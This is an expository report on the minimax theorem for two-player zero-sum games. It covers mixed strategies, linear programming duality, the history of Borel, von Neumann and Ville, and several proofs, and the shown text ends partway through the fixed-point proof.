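# The minimax theorem: why every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium and a linear program may have no solution

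## What are a zero-sum game, a mixed strategy and a linear program?

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. It belongs to game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose outcome depends on the choices of several people, and it concerns contests between two players in which whatever one wins the other loses. By the theorem, every such contest with finitely many choices has a value, which is the average amount that one player can secure whatever the opponent does and that the opponent can prevent her from exceeding.

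Linear programming is the mathematics of maximizing a quantity such as profit, or minimizing one such as cost, under linear limits. George Dantzig developed its main solution method in 1947, while working on planning problems for the US Air Force. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, recounts that Dantzig explained his ideas to von Neumann that October, and that von Neumann immediately connected them with his own theorem on games. The two subjects share much of their mathematics, but a finite zero-sum game always has a solution, while a linear program may have none.

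### Zero-sum games

A finite two-player zero-sum game consists of a table of numbers, the payoff matrix G. The row player chooses a row and the column player chooses a column, each without knowing the other's choice. The column player then pays the row player the entry where the two cross. If the entry is negative, the row player pays the column player instead. The players' gains always add up to zero, so a single matrix records the results for both. Choosing one row, or one column, is a pure strategy.

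This format also covers games with many moves. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, traces how von Neumann arrived at it. He started from games with many moves, some made by the players and some decided by chance, and meant the idea to cover everything from roulette to chess. He then defined a strategy as a complete plan that settles in advance what a player will do in every situation that could arise. Once both players have such a plan, only chance is left to affect the outcome, and von Neumann replaced the chance events with their average result. A long game between two people can thus be reduced, in principle, to one simultaneous choice of a row and a column.

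The example for the rest of the report has two rows and two columns.

| G | Column 1 | Column 2 | Smallest entry in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Largest entry in the column | 3 | 2 | |

Suppose both players judge each choice by its worst outcome. The row player could lose as much as 1 in row 1 and 2 in row 2, so the best payoff she can guarantee herself is −1. The column player could pay as much as 3 in column 1 and 2 in column 2, so the lowest limit he can put on his payment is 2.

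Her guarantee never exceeds his ceiling in any game. The entry where her cautious row meets his cautious column is at least her guarantee, because it lies in that row, and at most his ceiling, because it lies in that column. In some games the guarantee equals the ceiling. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, give the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0), where row 1 guarantees the row player 2 and column 1 caps the payment at 2. Such a pair of choices is an equilibrium, or saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

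G has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because at each of its four entries one player would gain by switching. At row 1 and column 1 the column player pays 3, so he would switch to column 2, where he receives 1. The row player would then switch to row 2, which pays her 2. The column player would return to column 1, where he receives 2, and the row player would return to row 1, where she receives 3. In pure strategies she can guarantee herself at least −1 and he can hold her to at most 2, but these guarantees don't determine how the difference of 3 is divided.

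### Mixed strategies and expected payoff

Von Neumann's remedy was to let the players randomise. In his version, as Kjeldsen describes it, a player chooses a probability for each number, draws a number from an urn that holds them in those proportions, and plays it. The list of probabilities is a mixed strategy, which this report writes as p for the row player and q for the column player. A pure strategy is the special case in which one probability is 1 and the others are 0. The opponent may know the probabilities but not the result of the draw, so he cannot tailor his reply to it.

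Take p = (2/5, 3/5) and q = (1/4, 3/4) in the game G. The players draw separately, so the probability of any combination is the product of the two probabilities. Row 1 meets column 1 with probability 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10, and the other three combinations have probabilities 3/10 (row 1, column 2), 3/20 (row 2, column 1) and 9/20 (row 2, column 2). Weighting each entry of G by its probability gives the expected payoff, the average per round if the players repeated this many times:

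3 × 1/10 − 1 × 3/10 − 2 × 3/20 + 2 × 9/20 = 3/5.

We can write this sum concisely as pᵀGq for a matrix of any size. The raised T turns the column p into a row, so that the usual rule of matrix multiplication applies. Etessami (2026) points out in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* that this product is the sum of all the matrix entries, each multiplied by its probability.

One can also do the sum in two stages, starting with the product pᵀG, which lists what p earns on average against each column. This is 3 × 2/5 − 2 × 3/5 = 0 against column 1 and −1 × 2/5 + 2 × 3/5 = 4/5 against column 2. If the column player mixes, the row player receives a weighted average of 0 and 4/5, which cannot be less than the smaller number, 0. So p guarantees her at least 0 against every reply, mixed or pure. By the same argument, we only need to check each column to find the guarantee of any mixed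 strategy. Similar reasoning applies to the column player. Against q, row 1 earns 0 and row 2 earns 1, so q limits the expected payoff to at most 1.

These two mixed strategies shrink the gap from 3 to 1, and better ones close it completely, with both guarantees at 1/2. When mixing is allowed, the max-min value of the game is the largest expected payoff the row player can guarantee, and the min-max value is the smallest expected payoff the column player can hold her to. When the two are equal, that number is the value of the game, v.

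A mixed strategy can be read as describing a population in which no individual randomises, as Osborne (2004) explains in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*. His example is Matching Pennies, where two players each show a coin and player 1 wins a dollar if the faces match and loses a dollar if they differ. If player 2 shows heads half the time, player 1 wins half the time whatever she does, so she has no reason to depart from an even mix, and the same holds for player 2. Suppose instead that chance selects the players of each round from two large populations, and that half of each population always shows heads and the other half always shows tails. Each player has a fixed habit but still faces an opponent who shows heads with probability 1/2. The mathematics is the same, so a reader who doubts that people randomise can take the probabilities p and q as shares of a population.

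The entries of G must be numbers whose averages rank gambles as the player does, and sums of money need not have this property. Osborne reports that a significant fraction of experimental subjects prefer a certain $2 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $10 million, an 89% chance of $2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $10 million to an 11% chance of $2 million. No assignment of numbers to the three prizes yields both preferences by averaging, because the first comparison is the second with an 89% chance of $2 million added to both sides. The choices were hypothetical, and experiments with ordinary research budgets find few such reversals. The minimax theorem holds regardless, because it is about averages of matrix entries, but such preferences do affect whether a given matrix describes the people who play.

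The set of all mixed strategies of one player is called a simplex. With two strategies, a mixed strategy is a pair of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. These pairs form the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The end points are the pure strategies and the midpoint is the even mix. With three strategies, the simplex is a flat triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Points on an edge of the triangle give at least one strategy probability 0, and the centre gives each strategy probability 1/3. With four strategies, the simplex is a solid tetrahedron. With more than four, it can't be drawn, but it is still the set of all lists of nonnegative numbers, one for each strategy, that add up to 1.

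### Linear programs and their duals

A linear program has nothing to do with computer code. Matoušek and Gärtner (2007), in *What Is It, and What For?*, explain that "programming" was a military word for plans and schedules, such as those for training or supply. A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan under linear limits. In the form that this report uses, it reads:

maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0.

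The list x contains the unknown quantities. The list c contains the worth of each unit, so the objective, cᵀx, is the total worth of the plan. Each row of the matrix A, together with the matching entry of b, sets one limit. An inequality between lists means that the inequality holds for every pair of matching entries.

Matoušek and Gärtner begin with an example in two variables: maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to

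- x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1
- x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 15
- 4x₁ − x₂ ≤ 10
- x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

Each inequality restricts the points to one side of a straight line. The points that satisfy all five form a polygon, the feasible region, with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (9/7, 16/7), (3, 2) and (5/2, 0). We can find the best point by sliding the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 outwards without turning it. The objective has the same value all along the line, and that value grows as the line moves. The line last touches the polygon at the corner (3, 2), which is the optimal solution, with an objective value of 5.

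We can prove that 5 is the maximum without a picture by using the limits to bound x₁ + x₂. Since x₁ and x₂ are not negative, x₁ + x₂ is at most x₁ + 6x₂, which the second limit caps at 15. Combining two limits gives a tighter bound. Adding one fifth of x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 15 to one fifth of 4x₁ − x₂ ≤ 10 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 + 2 = 5. Every feasible plan therefore scores at most 5, and (3, 2) scores exactly 5.

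The search for the best such blend is itself a linear program, the dual. Its unknowns are the weights y₁, y₂ and y₃ on the three limits:

minimise y₁ + 15y₂ + 10y₃ subject to −y₁ + y₂ + 4y₃ ≥ 1, y₁ + 6y₂ − y₃ ≥ 1 and all weights ≥ 0.

The two inequalities ensure that the blend gives each variable at least as large a coefficient as the objective does, and the quantity to minimise is the resulting bound. The blend above is the feasible point (0, 1/5, 1/5). For a general linear program, the dual is to minimise bᵀy subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0, where Aᵀ is A with its rows turned into columns. If x and y are feasible in their respective programs, the argument about blends becomes cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ bᵀy. The left inequality uses Aᵀy ≥ c and x ≥ 0, and the right one uses Ax ≤ b and y ≥ 0. This result is called weak duality. Strong duality is the much deeper theorem that the value of the best plan equals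 the best bound whenever both programs are feasible. Here both equal 5.

### Convex and compact sets

Proofs that a best strategy or a best plan exists rely on two properties of the set of available choices. One is convexity. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The triangle of mixed strategies is convex, since any blend of two mixed strategies is also a mixed strategy. The set that contains only the two pure strategies (1, 0) and (0, 1) is not convex, because it lacks the mixed strategies between them. The feasible region of a linear program is always convex, because if two plans satisfy a linear constraint, so does every weighted average of them.

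A set in ordinary finite-dimensional space is compact if it is closed and bounded. Closed means that it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to. Bounded means that it fits inside some ball of finite radius. The segment of numbers from 0 to 1, end points included, is compact. The set of all numbers from 0 upwards is closed but not bounded, so it is not compact, and it has no largest member. Every simplex is compact, because the entries of its points always lie between 0 and 1. The polygon in the example is also compact, but only because its particular limits enclose it on every side.

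### A game as a linear program

The row player's problem in a game fits the format of a linear program. She wants the largest number v that her mixed strategy earns against every column. For the matrix G, in the formulation that Etessami gives for any game, this is:

maximise v subject to 3p₁ − 2p₂ ≥ v, −p₁ + 2p₂ ≥ v, p₁ + p₂ = 1, p₁ ≥ 0 and p₂ ≥ 0.

The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns p₁, p₂ and v. The strategy (2/5, 3/5) with v = 0 is feasible but not optimal. To put the program in standard form, one can replace the equation with two opposite inequalities and write v, which may be negative, as the difference of two nonnegative unknowns. Von Stengel notes that the column player's problem is also a linear program, the dual of the row player's.

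The minimax theorem guarantees that this linear program has an optimal solution for every finite payoff matrix. Linear programs in general may have none, either because they are infeasible, meaning no plan satisfies all the constraints, or because they are unbounded, meaning feasible plans can make the objective arbitrarily large. Something about the way a payoff matrix is turned into a linear program must rule out both failures, and it is not obvious from the inequalities what that is.

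## What exactly does the minimax theorem guarantee?

For every payoff matrix G with finitely many rows and columns, there are a mixed strategy p* for the row player, a mixed strategy q* for the column player and a number v such that

- p*ᵀGq ≥ v for every mixed strategy q, and
- pᵀGq* ≤ v for every mixed strategy p.

This is the minimax theorem for finite games. With p* the row player receives at least v on average whatever her opponent does, and with q* the column player pays at most v on average whatever she does. Von Neumann wrote the same fact as an equation,

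max min pᵀGq = min max pᵀGq = v,

where the maximum is over p and the minimum over q. On the left the row player commits to p, the column player picks the reply that costs him least, and she chooses p with that reply in mind. On the right he commits first.

*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) presents the theorem as the answer to whether it is better to choose first or second. In the example game G, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 2), the order matters if the players use pure strategies. The row player gets −1 if she announces first and 2 if the column player does. But if the players announce only their probabilities and keep the result of the random draw secret, the order makes no difference.

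### The easy half

Half of von Neumann's equation, that the max-min value is at most the min-max value, can be proved without a deep theorem. The argument is the same as for pure strategies, with the payoff pᵀGq in place of the entry where row and column cross. This payoff is at least the guarantee of p, because q is one possible reply to p, and at most the ceiling of q, because p is one possible reply to q. The inequality follows by choosing the p with the best guarantee and the q with the lowest ceiling.

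The same argument proves the inequality for any real-valued function on any two nonempty sets. *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (2024) states it in this general form, with least upper bounds and greatest lower bounds replacing maxima and minima, which may not exist. The hard part of the theorem is proving that the two sides are equal.

The easy half also gives a quick way to check a solution. If a strategy p for the row player guarantees v and a strategy q for the column player concedes at most v, then both are optimal, because no row strategy can guarantee more than q concedes and no column strategy can concede less than p guarantees. *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination* (Voorneveld, 2024) builds its proof on this observation, so it only has to produce one such pair.

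### Equality and equilibrium

A game has an equilibrium exactly when its two values are equal and both are attained. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) proves this for arbitrary strategy sets and an arbitrary payoff function. For a matrix game, the proof is as follows.

Suppose first that (p*, q*) is an equilibrium with payoff w to the row player. The row player cannot gain by switching strategies, so they get at most w against q*. The column player cannot gain by switching either, so p* guarantees the row player at least w against every column strategy. The max-min value is therefore at least w and the min-max value at most w. Since the max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, both equal w, and p* attains the max-min value and q* the min-max value.

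Now suppose that the max-min and min-max values both equal v, and that p* attains the first and q* the second. By playing p* she gets at least v, and by playing q* he pays at most v, so the payoff when they play p* and q* is exactly v. She can get no more than v against q*, and he can pay no less than v against p*. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

The words "with both attained" matter in infinite games. Suppose the row player names a positive whole number n and pays 1/n, whatever the column player does. Her payoff can come as close to 0 as she likes without reaching it, so the best guarantee and the lowest ceiling are both 0 in the limiting sense. She can always do better by naming a larger number, so the game has no equilibrium.

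### Solving the example

Let the row player choose row 1 of G with probability s and row 2 with probability 1 − s. On average she earns 3s − 2(1 − s) = 5s − 2 against column 1 and −s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − 3s against column 2. Her guarantee is the smaller of these two averages. As s grows, the first rises and the second falls, so the smaller one is largest where they are equal, at s = 1/2. Both averages are then 1/2.

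If the column player chooses column 1 with probability t, row 1 earns 4t − 1 and row 2 earns 2 − 4t. The most the row player can earn is the larger of these, which is smallest when they are equal, at t = 3/8. Both rows then earn 1/2. So the optimal strategies are p = (1/2, 1/2) and q = (3/8, 5/8), and the value of the game is 1/2.

Neither player can gain by deviating. Against q, the row player earns 1/2 with either row, and therefore with any mixture of them. Against p, the column player loses 1/2 with either column. A player who deviates also loses nothing by it as long as the opponent doesn't change strategy, but the deviation weakens the deviator's guarantee. If the row player raises the probability of row 1 to 3/5, she earns only 1/5 against column 2.

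Equalising payoffs does not always give the best strategy. In Karlin and Peres's matrix with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0), a row player who plays row 1 with probability s earns 1 + s against column 1 and 3s against column 2. These are equal at s = 1/2, where she gets 3/2. But both payoffs rise with s, so she does better by always playing row 1, which guarantees her at least 2. The method works for G because one payoff rises with s while the other falls.

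The value of 1/2 is the row player's average payoff per round when both players use their optimal strategies. She wins 3 with probability 3/16, wins 2 with probability 5/16, loses 1 with probability 5/16 and loses 2 with probability 3/16, so on average she loses money in half of all rounds. The game would be fair if she paid the column player a fee of 1/2 per round. Von Stengel shows that adding a constant to every entry of a matrix shifts the value by that constant and leaves the optimal strategies unchanged, so the fee would give neither player a reason to play differently.

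The theorem also doesn't show a player how to exploit a weak opponent. If the column player always chose column 1, the optimal p would still earn only 1/2, while row 1 would earn 3. Jean Ville, a French mathematician whose proof of the theorem appeared in 1938, wrote in 1955 that a perfect chess player can learn from the theorem how to play against another perfect player, but not how to take full advantage of an imperfect one (*Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville*, Ville 2009). Kjeldsen reports a related criticism, that the minimax solution is too defensive because it shows players only the best they can do in the worst case.

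### One value, interchangeable strategies

A game may have several equilibria, but in a zero-sum game they all have the same payoff. Let (p, q) and (p′, q′) be two equilibria. Then

pᵀGq ≤ pᵀGq′ ≤ p′ᵀGq′.

The left inequality holds because q is the column player's best reply to p, and the right because p′ is the row player's best reply to q′. Swapping the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality between the outer terms, so all three payoffs equal v.

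It follows that any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. Even if p and q′ come from different solutions, p guarantees at least v and q′ concedes at most v, so (p, q′) is also an equilibrium. The players therefore don't need to agree on a solution beforehand. Von Neumann already had this result in 1928. According to Kjeldsen, he collected each player's optimal strategies in a set and noted that every pairing across the two sets yields the value of the game.

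Each of these sets is convex. If p and p′ both earn at least v against every q, so does any weighted average of them, because its payoff against q is the same weighted average of two numbers that are at least v. A player therefore has either exactly one optimal strategy or infinitely many. The row player has exactly one in G, because any s other than 1/2 lowers her guarantee. If G had a third row with the entries 1/2 and 1/2, the value would still be 1/2, because the new row would also earn exactly 1/2 against the column player's optimal strategy. The row player could then guarantee 1/2 by mixing rows 1 and 2 evenly, by always playing row 3, or by using any weighted average of these two strategies.

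### Equilibria outside zero-sum games

John Nash extended equilibrium to games with any number of players and any payoffs. Forgó's *Contribution of Hungarian Mathematicians to Game Theory* defines a Nash equilibrium as a list of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Nash's theorem, which he proved with a fixed-point argument, is that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. The existence of equilibrium therefore carries over from zero-sum games to all finite games, but the properties in the previous subsection do not.

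Consider two people who must each choose A or B without consulting each other. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players choose A, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if both choose B. Each player gets 2 in the first equilibrium and 1 in the second. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/3, so A and B both earn the other player an expected 2/3. The three equilibria have different payoffs, so the game has no single value.

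The strategies are not interchangeable either. If the row player plays A from one equilibrium and the column player plays B from the other, both get 0, and each would do better by switching to the other's choice. Mixing the two strategies equally also doesn't produce an equilibrium. If both players choose A half the time, A earns 1 on average and B earns 1/2, so each would switch to A. The chain of inequalities above relies on the zero-sum property that any reply that is better for the column player is worse for the row player. In this game, one player's switch from B to A can benefit both.

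Equilibrium strategies also offer less protection in such games. Choosing A with probability 1/3 guarantees a player 2/3 on average, whatever the other player does, and no strategy guarantees more. The equilibrium at A gives three times as much, but choosing A guarantees nothing, because the other player might choose B. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy always gives a player the best possible guarantee.

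### Borel, von Neumann and Ville

Émile Borel asked the central question before von Neumann answered it. Ville, who wrote up Borel's lectures on games of chance, describes Borel's approach in *Game theory, duality, economic growth* (2009, first published in French in 1983). Each player has a library of instruction manuals, which correspond to von Neumann's strategies. There may be no best manual, because manual A1 can beat B1, which beats A2, which beats B2, which beats A1. Mixed strategies, in which players pick manuals at random, solve this problem, and skill then means choosing the probabilities well.

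In notes published between 1921 and 1927, Borel studied symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and the same prospects. He asked whether a player can always find a mixture of strategies that at least breaks even on average against every reply. The minimax theorem implies that she can, since the value of a symmetric game is 0. According to Kjeldsen, Borel showed in 1921 that such a mixture always exists with three pure strategies, but he expected this to fail in general. By 1923 he had a proof for five and thought that seven would probably work too, though not larger numbers. In 1926 he left the general question open.

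Historians disagree about why Borel doubted the theorem. Luca Dell'Aglio has argued that Borel was working on a different problem from von Neumann's, because he wrote about the advantage of being the better psychologist. Kjeldsen disagrees. In his calculations for three and five strategies, Borel looked for a mixture that protects a player even if the opponent learns it, and psychology is no help against such a mixture. She attributes the difference to method. Borel examined one player's mixture at a time, whereas von Neumann considered both players' choices together, which led him to compare the max-min and min-max values. Her explanation seems stronger because it rests on the calculations Borel did.

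Von Neumann presented his theorem in Göttingen in December 1926 and submitted the paper in July 1927. He wrote that he learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the proofs. Kjeldsen finds this credible because von Neumann waited until May 1928 to send a short announcement to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, and he would probably have sent it sooner if he had known of a rival. *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* records that Borel communicated the announcement to the Academy.

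Von Neumann's 1928 paper proved the theorem for every continuous payoff function that meets two convexity conditions. Against any fixed opposing strategy, the row player's strategies that earn at least a given amount must form a convex set, and so must the column player's strategies that lose at most a given amount. The expected payoff pᵀGq of a matrix game is the simplest case. Von Neumann had no comparable result for games with more than two players.

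Ville came to the theorem through Borel, who pointed him to von Neumann's article. The proof was too difficult for an elementary course, so Ville looked for one that would show why the two values agree. In his recollections he describes his starting point as a drawing of two sloping planes that meet like a gabled roof. For the game G the roof consists of the lines 5s − 2 and 2 − 3s, and its peak, at s = 1/2, is the row player's best guarantee. Ville's idea was to balance a level surface on the peak by averaging the slopes. In G the weights 3/8 and 5/8 do this, because

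3/8 × (5s − 2) + 5/8 × (2 − 3s) = 1/2 for every s.

These weights are the column player's optimal strategy, and the height of the level surface is the ceiling he can enforce. Ville used the theory of convex sets to extend this picture to more dimensions, in a proof published in 1938 in a volume of Borel's treatise on probability. Borel's chapter on games in that volume does not mention von Neumann.

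Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who was writing a book with von Neumann, found Ville's proof by chance in a Princeton library. Morgenstern noted in his diary on Christmas Eve 1941 that von Neumann had not known of the proof or of Borel's volume, and von Neumann had since found simpler, purely algebraic proofs. Their book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, appeared in 1944 with a proof in this style and established game theory as a subject.

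The dispute over credit came in 1953, when Maurice Fréchet published English translations of three of Borel's notes and called Borel the initiator of game theory. Fréchet also wrote that in proving the minimax theorem, von Neumann had "simply entered an open door", because others had long since proved equivalent or more general theorems about linear inequalities. Von Neumann agreed that Borel had been the first to introduce mixed strategies, but replied that Borel had not even guessed that the theorem was true, and that there could be no theory of games without it.

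Fréchet had a point about the logic, since the theorem follows quickly from results that Hermann Minkowski and Gyula Farkas had published by 1901. But Borel's experience suggests that the theorem was not easy to find, because he worked on the question for years with those results in print and expected the theorem to be false. Kjeldsen adds that equivalent theorems can still differ in importance, because the field in which a theorem arises determines which new questions it prompts.

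Von Neumann's reply also included a short chronology of the theorem, which Ville quotes. In it he credited Ville with discovering the connection with convex sets, ten years after the first proof, but added that even this connection gives neither the entire story of the theorem nor the simplest one. He also wrote that his 1928 proof rested on the theory of fixed points, which are points that a mapping sends to themselves. Kjeldsen finds no mention of fixed points in the 1928 paper, although she shows that its last step can be reread in those terms. She concludes that von Neumann recognised the connection only later. His 1937 paper on an expanding economy supports her conclusion, because its title mentions a fixed-point theorem and in it he describes the resulting solution of the game problem as new.

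## How is the minimax theorem proved?

Ville's proof with convex sets was far simpler than von Neumann's original, and mathematicians have since found many more. One uses induction on the size of the matrix, another uses elementary algebra, a third uses a fixed-point theorem, and a fourth uses a rule for learning from repeated play. Others deduce the theorem from strong duality or from older theorems on linear inequalities.

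Let u be the max-min value of a payoff matrix G and w its min-max value. The easy half of the theorem gives u ≤ w, so each proof only has to show that w ≤ u.

### Loomis's induction

Lynn Loomis, an American mathematician, published his proof in 1946. It starts from each player's problem taken separately. The guarantee of a mixed strategy p is the smallest entry of pᵀG, and it changes continuously as p changes. A continuous function on a nonempty compact set has a largest value, and the simplex is compact, so some strategy p has the best possible guarantee, u. In the same way, the ceiling of a column strategy q is the largest entry of Gq, and some q has the lowest possible ceiling, w. So far the only link between the two numbers is

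u ≤ pᵀGq ≤ w.

The induction is on the number of rows plus the number of columns. If G has one row and one column, both values equal its single entry. For a larger matrix, we assume the theorem holds for every matrix with fewer rows and columns in total.

Suppose first that the row player's expected payoff is w for every row against q, and u for every column against p. Then pᵀGq is an average of numbers that all equal w, and also an average of numbers that all equal u, so u = w.

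Otherwise either some row has a payoff below w against q, or some column has a payoff above u against p. Suppose it is a row, row k. (For a column, the same argument works with the players exchanged.) We delete row k. At least one row remains, because w is the largest entry of Gq and so some other row has a payoff of exactly w. By the induction hypothesis, the smaller game has a value, v′, and the column player has a strategy q′ that holds every remaining row to at most v′. Deleting a row only removes one of the row player's options, so it cannot raise either of the two values. Hence v′ ≤ u and v′ ≤ w.

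The main step is to prove that v′ = w. Suppose instead that v′ is less than w, and let the column player shift a small share ε of his probability from q to q′:

q(ε) = (1 − ε)q + εq′.

This is a mixed strategy because the simplex is convex. Each remaining row earns at most (1 − ε)w + εv′ against it, which is less than w. Row k also earns less than w if ε is small enough, because it earned strictly less than w against q. ε must be small because q′ was chosen for a game without row k, so row k may earn more than w against q′. Every row then earns less than w against q(ε), which contradicts the definition of w as the lowest possible ceiling. So v′ = w, and since v′ ≤ u ≤ w, u = w.

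The game G with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 2) illustrates the shift. Suppose q = (1/4, 3/4) were optimal for the column player. Row 1 earns 0 against it and row 2 earns 1, so the min-max value would be 1, and row 1 falls short of it. Without row 1, the column player would always choose column 1, where he receives 2. If he shifts a tenth of his probability to that strategy, he plays column 1 with probability 0.325. Row 1 then earns 0.3 and row 2 earns 0.7, so the most the row player can earn drops from 1 to 0.7, and 1 cannot be the min-max value. A shift of one sixth gives the optimal strategy (3/8, 5/8). A shift of one half is too large, because row 1 then earns 3/2, more than the original 1.

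In Karlin and Peres's matrix with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0), the induction reduces the game to a single entry. The column player's optimal strategy is column 1, which limits the row player to at most 2. Row 2 earns only 1 against it, so we can delete row 2. In the remaining game, with the single row (2, 3), column 2 gives the row player 3, which is more than the max-min value of 2, so we can delete column 2. The remaining entry, 2, is the value of the original game.

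Loomis proved a slightly more general theorem. For any two matrices A and B of the same size, with every entry of B positive, there are mixed strategies x for the columns and y for the rows, and a number v, such that Ax ≤ vBx and yᵀA ≥ vyᵀB. If A lists payoffs and B lists how long each round lasts, then v is a rate of payment per unit of time. When every entry of B is 1, this is the minimax theorem. The general version also follows from the minimax theorem. The value of the game A − αB varies continuously with α, and it is positive when α is very negative and negative when α is very large. So it equals 0 for some α, and that α is the required v.

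Von Stengel calls this little-known proof his favourite and argues that it belongs in every textbook. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned it in their book, and Guillermo Owen later rediscovered its main idea. Von Stengel's paper began as an attempt to extend the induction to a direct proof of strong duality. The extension would require optimal strategies with a further property, but deleting a row or column can change which strategies have it.

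The induction is short, but it gives no way to calculate the optimal strategies p and q. It begins by taking them to exist, which they do because the simplex is compact.

### Eliminating one unknown at a time

Voorneveld's proof does produce the strategies, and it needs no limits. It uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities that Joseph Fourier described in 1826 for a particular problem and Theodore Motzkin rediscovered in his 1936 doctoral thesis. The method removes the unknowns one by one, much as school algebra does with linear equations. Voorneveld derives the minimax theorem directly from elimination, whereas earlier authors used elimination to prove Farkas' lemma or strong duality and then derived the theorem from those results.

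For the game G, the column player wants the smallest number v for which some mixed strategy (q₁, q₂) holds both rows to at most v. The conditions are:

- (a) 3q₁ − q₂ ≤ v
- (b) −2q₁ + 2q₂ ≤ v
- (c) q₁ ≥ 0
- (d) q₂ ≥ 0
- (e) q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1
- (f) q₁ + q₂ ≥ 1

To remove q₁, rewrite every condition that contains it as a bound on q₁. Conditions (a) and (e) become the upper bounds (q₂ + v)/3 and 1 − q₂. Conditions (b), (c) and (f) become the lower bounds q₂ − v/2, 0 and 1 − q₂. A suitable q₁ exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. That gives six comparisons, from which q₁ has disappeared. Comparing (f) with (e) gives 1 − q₂ ≤ 1 − q₂, which is always true. The other five, together with (d), are bounds on q₂:

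| Lower bounds on q₂ | Obtained from | Upper bounds on q₂ | Obtained from |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3 − v)/4 | (a) and (f) | 5v/4 | (a) and (b) |
| −v | (a) and (c) | 1/2 + v/4 | (b) and (e) |
| 0 | (d) | 1 | (c) and (e) |

Removing q₂ in the same way gives nine inequalities. Two of them, (3 − v)/4 ≤ 5v/4 and (3 − v)/4 ≤ 1/2 + v/4, require v ≥ 1/2. The other seven hold for every v ≥ 0. So the smallest possible v is 1/2, which is the min-max value.

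Working backwards gives the column player's strategy. With v = 1/2, the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound on q₂ are both 5/8, so q₂ = 5/8. The bounds on q₁ then allow only q₁ = 3/8.

The row player's strategy is hidden in the calculation. Each comparison adds positive multiples of earlier inequalities, so the final inequality v ≥ 1/2 is itself a combination of the original conditions. Tracing (3 − v)/4 ≤ 5v/4 back to its origins gives half of (a), half of (b) and half of (f). Half of (a) plus half of (b) is

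(q₁ + q₂)/2 ≤ v,

and by (f) the left side is at least 1/2. The weights on the two row conditions, (1/2, 1/2), are the row player's optimal strategy.

For every payoff matrix, eliminating the probabilities likewise leaves finitely many inequalities in v alone. Some v satisfies them, because any mixed strategy works if v is large enough. They also bound v from below, because no strategy can hold every row below the smallest entry of the matrix. So the smallest permissible v is the largest of finitely many lower bounds, and this number is w.

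The inequality v ≥ w is then a combination of the original conditions with nonnegative weights. Let p be the list of weights on the row conditions. The number v appears only in those conditions, once in each, and it must appear exactly once in the result, so the weights in p add up to 1. They therefore form a mixed strategy. Let sⱼ be the weight on the condition qⱼ ≥ 0. The weights on the two conditions that make the probabilities add up to 1 contribute −w to the coefficient of every qⱼ. Since each qⱼ must cancel,

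(pᵀG)ⱼ − sⱼ − w = 0 for every column j.

So p earns w + sⱼ ≥ w against column j. The row player can therefore guarantee w, so w ≤ u.

This argument uses only arithmetic and comparisons between numbers, so, as Voorneveld points out, it needs neither compact strategy sets nor continuous payoffs. It therefore still works when every number in it is rational. If a game's payoffs are rational, its value is rational too, and each player has an optimal strategy with rational probabilities.

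However, elimination can become very laborious. If a system has 20 inequalities, and half of them bound an unknown from above and half from below, removing that unknown leaves 100 inequalities. A second step with the same even split leaves 2,500, and a third step leaves more than 1.5 million.

### The fixed-point proof

Luitzen Brouwer proved in 1911 that every continuous mapping from a nonempty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space into itself has a fixed point, which is a point that the mapping sends to itself. Shizuo Kakutani extended this theorem in 1941 to mappings that assign a set of points to each point. Let S be a nonempty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space, and let F assign to each point x of S a nonempty convex subset F(x) of S. Suppose also that F has a closed graph, meaning that if points x₁, x₂, … approach x, and points y₁ in F(x₁), y₂ in F(x₂), … approach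 y, then y lies in F(x). Then some point x belongs to its own set F(x). According to Glicksberg (1952), Kakutani used this result to derive the minimax theorem for finite games.

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) used the same theorem, at David Gale's suggestion, for games with any number of players. A list of strategies, one for each player, "counters" another list if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself, so it is a fixed point of the mapping that sends each list to the set of lists that counter it.

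For two players, each point is a pair (p, q). The set F(p, q) contains every pair (p′, q′) in which p′ is a best reply to q and q′ is a best reply to p. F satisfies Kakutani's conditions.

The set of all pairs is nonempty, compact and convex, because it is the product of two simplices.

Each set F(p, q) is nonempty. Against a fixed q, any row that earns the most is a best reply, because no mixture of rows can earn more. The same holds for the column player.

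Each F(p, q) is convex. If two strategies both earn the highest possible payoff against q, so does any weighted average of them, because expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities.

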